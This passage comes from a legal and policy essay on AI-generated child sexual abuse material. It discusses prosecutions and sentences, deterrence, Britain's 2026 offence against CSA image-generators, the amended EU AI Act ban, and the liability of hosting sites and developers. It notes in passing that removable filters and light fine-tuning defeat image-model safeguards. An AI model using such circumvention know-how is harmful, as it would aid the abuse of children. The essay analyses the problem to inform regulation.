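A police witness told the appeal court that he could not say whether a model trained on adult pornography and drawings of children could produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues' experiment with blond hair and eyeglasses suggests that models can at least combine simpler things they have learned separately. If that holds here, the finished pictures can't prove that someone trained the model on CSAM, and prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the training files.

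### Sentences in other cases

The longest well-known British sentence involved much more than synthetic images. In October 2024 a court sentenced Hugh Nelson, aged 27, to 18 years in prison after an undercover investigator caught him. ABC News' *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* reports that he took commissions in chatrooms for images of children and admitted encouraging the rape of a child. According to heise online's *England*, he made about £5,000 in 18 months, and the authorities classed his images as indecent photographs.

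Nelson's sentence is 12 times as long as the Danish seller's, but the two men committed different crimes. Encouraging the rape of a real child would bring a long sentence without any AI, so the gap does not measure how much more severely Britain punishes AI-generated CSAM.

American sentences are just as difficult to interpret. The US Department of Justice's *Charlotte Man Sentenced* reports a sentence of six and a half years for a man who had more than 30,000 AI-generated files, but also over 8,600 other CSAM files, and who had used an AI platform to undress real people in existing pictures. In June 2026 a jury in Missouri took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused children. He too had CSAM showing real children, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026).

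In an Alaskan case, a man contacted the police in August 2024 to report an airman's sexual interest in children and gave them two abuse images the airman had sent him. The US Department of Justice's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* reports that the man who contacted the police was himself later sentenced to 5.8 years for receiving CSAM and creating AI-generated abuse images.

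In all five of these American convictions, including those in Ohio and Kansas, the defendant also had abuse images of real children. *Anderegg* might have removed a charge from some of the cases, but it would not have made any of the five men innocent. The cases suggest that the ruling's immediate effect may be smaller than its constitutional importance, but they aren't a representative sample and can't show how often prosecutors pursue people who have only synthetic images.

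### What prosecution has changed

Prosecution has produced clear results against individual offenders. Danish police stopped a man selling images and used his case to find some of his customers. While he and Nelson are in prison, they can't easily take new orders. But the Danish investigators could not determine how many of the seller's images his customers had downloaded, and a conviction does not delete those copies.

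Prosecutions deter when other people decide not to offend because they fear punishment. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many people made abuse images and how many would have done so without the prosecutions. Arrest counts and sentence totals do not measure it.

The IWF's hotline found fewer AI-generated still images in 2025, the year of Operation Cumberland, but far more videos. These figures can't establish whether the arrests had an effect, because changes in technology and in where analysts searched could easily hide it.

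Courts sometimes impose longer sentences in the hope of deterring others, though their doing so is not evidence that it works. Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmanian court warns AI-generated child abuse material creates ‘special need’* reports that an Australian court dismissed an appeal against a two-year sentence, with at least one year to be served, on the grounds that such material called for tough sentencing.

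In April 2023 the Danish seller wrote that he didn't think the police in his country would care, although he expected them to detain him if he showed them the images. By July he was writing "in 12 months i'm in jail anyway", but the fear of prison evidently did not stop him, and he continued until November. His messages don't show whether the fear of being caught kept other people from starting, which is what deterrence is supposed to do.

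The chance of detection probably limits deterrence more than the length of sentences does. Suppose police catch one in 1,000 people who make images privately. If everyone caught serves 18 months, the average penalty across all 1,000 is about half a day in prison. If each serves 18 years, the average is still less than a week. A longer sentence is also unlikely to deter a man who believes he will never be caught.

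In each of the known cases, the police found the offender because he had involved someone else in what he was doing. Anderegg allegedly sent images through a platform that checked for such material. Nelson dealt with strangers, one of whom was an investigator, and the Danish seller's subscribers had paid to join a service that the police later dismantled. The man in Alaska contacted the police himself.

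A man who downloads an open-weight model and uses it offline does not have to do any of these things. Police may still find his images if they search his computer for another reason, or if someone who lives with him reports him. Otherwise he is unlikely to be caught, and that would still be true if the Supreme Court overturned *Anderegg*. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how many such people there are.

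Researchers could in principle use the ruling to study deterrence by comparing how behaviour changes in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, where keeping obscene synthetic images at home now carries less legal risk, with how it changes in neighbouring states. But the ruling changed the risk only for people who share nothing, and they rarely appear in reports to NCMEC. An anonymous survey might reach some of them, if they would answer truthfully and knew what the Seventh Circuit had decided.

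## British and European laws against the generators themselves

Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already a crime in Britain before 2026, but models adapted to produce it were legal. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that offenders were selling such models at a large profit. It also cites an anonymous webpage, found by the IWF, that linked to models of 128 named victims. Deleting the pictures made with such a model does little for the victim if the model's owner can make more.

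Two laws passed in 2026 target image generators themselves. The British law criminalises making, keeping or supplying a model meant for producing CSAM. The European Union's law regulates products and can make the developer of an ordinary image generator liable for inadequate safeguards.

### The British offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a CSA image-generator. This means a thing made or adapted "for use for creating" CSA images or helping to create them. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers both an adapter on a memory stick and a website that makes such images to order.

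The Act's definition of a CSA image includes indecent photographs of children, indecent images that look like photographs of children, and most of the drawings and other non-realistic images that British law already prohibits. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the rules for registered sex offenders.

The words "for use" limit the offence considerably. Prosecutors have to show that someone made or adapted the model to produce CSAM, not just that it can. If the capability were enough, anyone with an ordinary image generator might be breaking the law.

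Once prosecutors have shown what a model is for, they don't have to prove that the person who possessed or supplied it knew its purpose. It is a defence for that person to prove that they did not know the purpose and had no cause to suspect it. The Act gives no such defence to someone who makes or adapts a generator, presumably because that person would know its purpose.

Whose purpose counts is less clear when a file changes hands. Suppose a man downloads an adapter made for lawful adult pornography and plans to use it to make CSAM. His purpose is criminal, but nobody made or adapted the file for that use. He would commit an offence by making the images, but perhaps not by possessing the adapter. The offence of supplying a generator of fake intimate images avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable person would think the defendant supplied it for.

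The Act also protects people who receive a generator without asking for it and do not keep it for an unreasonable time. It provides defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom. Ministers can authorise others to hold generators for testing. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

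The offence applies throughout the United Kingdom. In March 2026 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the government had amended the Bill to make it clear and consistent across the country (Hansard, 2026).

However, the offence did not come into force with the first parts of the Act on 29 June. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as "prospective" on 25 August, so nobody could have been charged with it before then. It can't apply to anything people did before it comes into force, but someone who downloaded an abuse adapter in 2024 and still has it on that date will be breaking the law from then on, because possession is ongoing.

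Police still have to find the adapter. Another part of the Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock any device the officers reasonably suspect contains CSAM. According to the government's factsheet, a scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for abuse images already in a police database. It would miss a new adapter, but it could find known images on the same device and lead to a full search.

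Other changes cover people who help offenders without supplying a model. It was already illegal to possess a manual on sexually abusing children, and the Act extends that offence to instructions for making AI-generated CSAM. The Act also makes it an offence to run or maintain an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. This could apply to the administrator of a forum where offenders trade adapters, even if he never makes or downloads one.

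### The EU prohibition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products and bans some practices. The European Commission reviewed these bans and found that they did not cover systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary. In February 2026, EU governments discussed extending the bans to such systems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries to discuss banning sexual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM*, reported growing political support but legal and procedural concerns about the scope and timing of the change.

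Negotiators reached a political agreement in May, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new bans have applied since 2 December, the date given in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the new wording. Article 5(1)(bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. A provider may not put such a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

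- Generating CSAM is the system's intended purpose.
- Generating CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. The Act's bans apply to free and open-source systems, although many of these are exempt from its other rules.

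The law's preamble lists possible safeguards. A developer can build two of them into an open-weight model, by cleaning its training data and training it to refuse. Most of the others, such as checking prompts, filtering results and detecting abuse, depend on whoever runs the model. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of generating CSAM. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical modification.

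The AI Act also bans using a system to generate CSAM. The ban applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. It could cover a business that makes abuse images for sale, but someone who makes them for personal use would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law.

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €1.4 million, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million.

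The EU is dealing with criminal law separately, by replacing its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026, and a committee of the European Parliament voted on it in November. The full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to adopt the directive, and each country must then write it into national law. Until then, each country's existing laws determine whether keeping an abuse adapter is a crime in itself. The IWF (2026) urged the EU to act when publishing its figures for the first half of the year, which included AI-generated images of children under two.

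### Three examples

The British and EU laws affect three kinds of people differently: someone who makes an abuse adapter, a developer who takes too little care, and a careful developer whose model a stranger retrains. The table shows the most likely result for each once both laws apply.

| What happens | British generator offence | EU prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains an adapter on abuse images and gives it to others | The maker and those who knowingly keep it are guilty | The maker may escape, because an adapter may not count as an AI system |
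| A company releases a general-purpose open-weight model with weak safeguards | The company is not guilty | The company is probably liable if users can readily generate CSAM |
| A stranger retrains a well-protected model to produce CSAM | The stranger is guilty and the developer is not | The developer is probably not liable, but this depends on how much modification counts as significant |

In Britain, the main difficulty in prosecuting someone over an abuse adapter would be proving what the adapter is for. Its maker may have given it an innocent name, so prosecutors would look for training images on his computer or messages describing what it does. Gaussian probing could help, but it wrongly flags some ordinary adapters, so a positive result would be a better reason to investigate someone than to convict him.

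The EU ban applies to AI systems, and according to the AI Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An adapter is even less complete, because it doesn't work without a base model. A business that offers the adapter and a base model through a website clearly supplies a system. Someone who shares the adapter for free on a forum may not be supplying a system. They may not be putting it on the market either, because the Act limits that to commercial activity.

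The British government states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of the offence supports this for general-purpose models. A company whose image generator has weak safeguards may know that some people will misuse it, but the company has not made the generator for that use, even if it was extremely careless.

Such a company is the main target of the EU's second test. It could argue that it published only a model, not a system, especially if it released the weights without software to run them. But the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union mentions open-source releases when it discusses how developers should respond to misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of those releases.

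A separate safety filter would probably not be enough to protect the developer, because switching it off is an obvious way to misuse an open-weight model and is hardly a significant technical modification. A developer that released the first version of Stable Diffusion today with only a licence and a removable filter would have difficulty meeting the EU test.

The law also doesn't set a failure rate at which CSAM becomes a "reproducible outcome". If a model produced a prohibited picture once in 1,000 attempts, a user would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of getting one, by the formula that Creţu and colleagues used. At ten seconds each, that would take a little over eight hours. A developer could say that it had reduced the risk far more than most of its competitors, and a regulator could reply that a home computer can still produce such a picture overnight.

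British law holds the person who retrains the model responsible. They commit the offence as soon as they have made the generator, even if they have not yet used it.

Whether the EU ban reaches the original developer depends largely on what counts as a "significant" modification. There is a good case for including retraining, because it changes what the model can do. But it can take very little effort, especially for someone who only has to load a finished adapter. The developer is probably not liable if courts judge a modification by its effect, but if they judge it by the effort required, the developer could be liable for misuse that no known safeguard reliably prevents.

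The first interpretation fits the law better, because the preamble makes the state of the art the standard for safeguards, and existing methods do not reliably withstand deliberate retraining. But it also leaves out the misuse that matters most on offenders' forums, so a developer could comply with the EU law while offenders continued to adapt its models.

Even a careful developer may have to respond when it learns of misuse. The preamble calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how its developer released it. For an open-weight model, that could mean improving the next version, stopping distribution of the old one and asking hosting sites to remove copies.

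### Developers abroad and hosting sites

The British offence covers British nationals and companies even when they act abroad. It does not cover foreigners abroad in the same way, so one who makes an abuse adapter there may fall outside it. A British customer who keeps the adapter would still be breaking the law.

The EU's product rules apply to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The rules therefore formally cover American and Chinese developers. A large company with European customers has good reason to comply because it could lose revenue. But a small foreign laboratory that gives its weights away may have no office, staff or money in Europe, and regulators would find it hard to collect a fine from it.

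Another problem is that a ban on placing systems on the market could probably do little about older models now. The AI Act normally treats a product as "placed on the market" when its provider first makes it available in the EU. Stability AI's early models reached users in 2022, and Runway has stopped distributing version 1.5.

Hosting sites have considerable protection under the British offence. A site does not commit it by storing a user's file if the site did not know at upload that the file was a CSA image-generator and removes it promptly after finding out. This protection applies even if the site had grounds for suspicion, whereas an ordinary person who possesses or supplies a generator has to prove that they had no cause to suspect what it was.

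This protects sites that could not realistically inspect every upload, but it gives them little reason to screen any. A site that screens its uploads learns about more generators and so has to remove more of them. The incentive to screen would have to come from other laws, such as Australia's industry standard.

The exemption covers storage, but users can also train adapters through Civitai, and Hugging Face runs many models on its own servers. If a user trains an adapter to generate abuse images through a site, the site's equipment has made the generator, but for the user's purpose. A court would probably hesitate to convict a site that knew nothing about the training. The site's position would be much weaker if it had received specific warnings about the user and let him continue.

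The EU's ban has a similar gap. A site that stores someone else's model is not normally its provider, because it neither developed the model nor markets it under its own name. A site that offers the model as a working app has more control over it and is harder to classify. This uncertainty could affect many of the image apps on Hugging Face, few of which check the images they generate for prohibited content.

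### Should developers be liable?

Before introducing the Bill, British ministers considered a broader offence that could reach technology firms whose products enabled people to make AI-generated CSAM, according to PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models*. The Act instead targets people who make or hold specialised generators. It also lets ministers make regulations on the risks of illegal AI-generated content, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, so they may be able to put more duties on AI companies without a new Act.

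The case for applying the law to developers is that they can act before anyone is harmed. Police have to find each abuse adapter separately, often on a private computer. A developer chooses the training data and safeguards once, and those choices affect everyone who uses the model. Without a legal duty, a company that spends money on safety has to compete with others that release similar models without that expense.

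Open-source developers have reason to object that they would be held responsible for other people's crimes. They can't supervise users or recall copies, and many are universities or small groups without a legal department. If they don't know which safeguards a regulator will accept, they may keep their weights private. That would reduce the independent research, competition and privacy that open models make possible, while people who want to make CSAM could still use older models.

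The EU law answers part of this objection. It takes account of what is reasonable for a particular system, and it does not require perfect safeguards or make a developer liable for every abusive picture. Its preamble also states that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. But "reasonable" and "adequate" are hard standards to apply before regulators or courts have decided some cases, and a small developer may not want to be the first case.

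Developers must show that their safeguards work, but testing a model for CSAM can itself break the law. The EU ban exempts legitimate testing where national law provides a suitable defence, so whether a developer can prove that it complies could depend on the country it works in.

Another objection to the bans concerns civil liberties. A developer worried about a fine may remove all nudity from its model, including figure drawing and medical illustration, because that is easier than preventing only illegal images. The Official Journal of the European Union acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression but defends them as narrow and proportionate. Although their wording leaves lawful nudity alone, their effect may be broader because developers don't yet have a dependable way to remove one kind of sexual image without affecting others.

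The argument for some developer liability is strong when a company has ignored practical safeguards already in use. Filtering known CSAM out of the training data and testing a model before release are reasonable requirements. The argument is much weaker when the misuse depends on deliberate retraining, because no safeguard against that exists yet for developers to adopt. A fine could still lead a developer to keep the weights private. Lawmakers who want that result should defend it openly, because it would also affect every lawful user of open models.

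### The United States

The United States has no federal offence of possessing or supplying a model made to produce CSAM. Prosecutors can charge the model's owner over illegal images, including any real abuse images he used to train it, but not over the model alone. If he got the model from someone else and has not yet made any images with it, they may have nothing to charge him with.

The STOP CSAM Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2025, would not fill this gap. It is mainly about online services and would make it easier for victims to sue companies that host or promote CSAM. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose it, largely because they fear companies would weaken encryption to avoid lawsuits.

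An American offence modelled on the British one would also face constitutional challenges. A ban on adapters trained on photographs of a real victim would be easier to defend than a ban on adapters that produce only invented children. A defendant charged over the second kind could argue that Congress may not ban a tool for making images that the First Amendment partly protects. *Anderegg* would help him only a little, because it concerned possession of images at home rather than the software that produced them.

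### Measuring the effects

The EU ban took effect only in December 2026, and the British offence was not yet in force by late August. It is too early to know whether either has led developers to improve their safeguards, hosting sites to remove more adapters or offenders to stop making them. Any change in the number of abuse images during 2026 would be poor evidence of these laws' effects.

Wang and colleagues counted models advertised on public hosting sites for sexual content involving minors, up to May 2026. Their count gives researchers a useful baseline. Repeating the search a year after both laws apply would show whether such models had become harder to find. Researchers would also have to check whether makers had only changed their descriptions, since the count depends on how models are advertised.

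Prosecutions will be easier to count, but a rise could mean that more people have abuse generators or that police are getting better at finding them. For the EU ban, the most informative evidence would be absolute failure rates for new open-weight models, measured before release and again after light fine-tuning. This would require developers to publish the figures that Black Forest Labs left out for FLUX.2.
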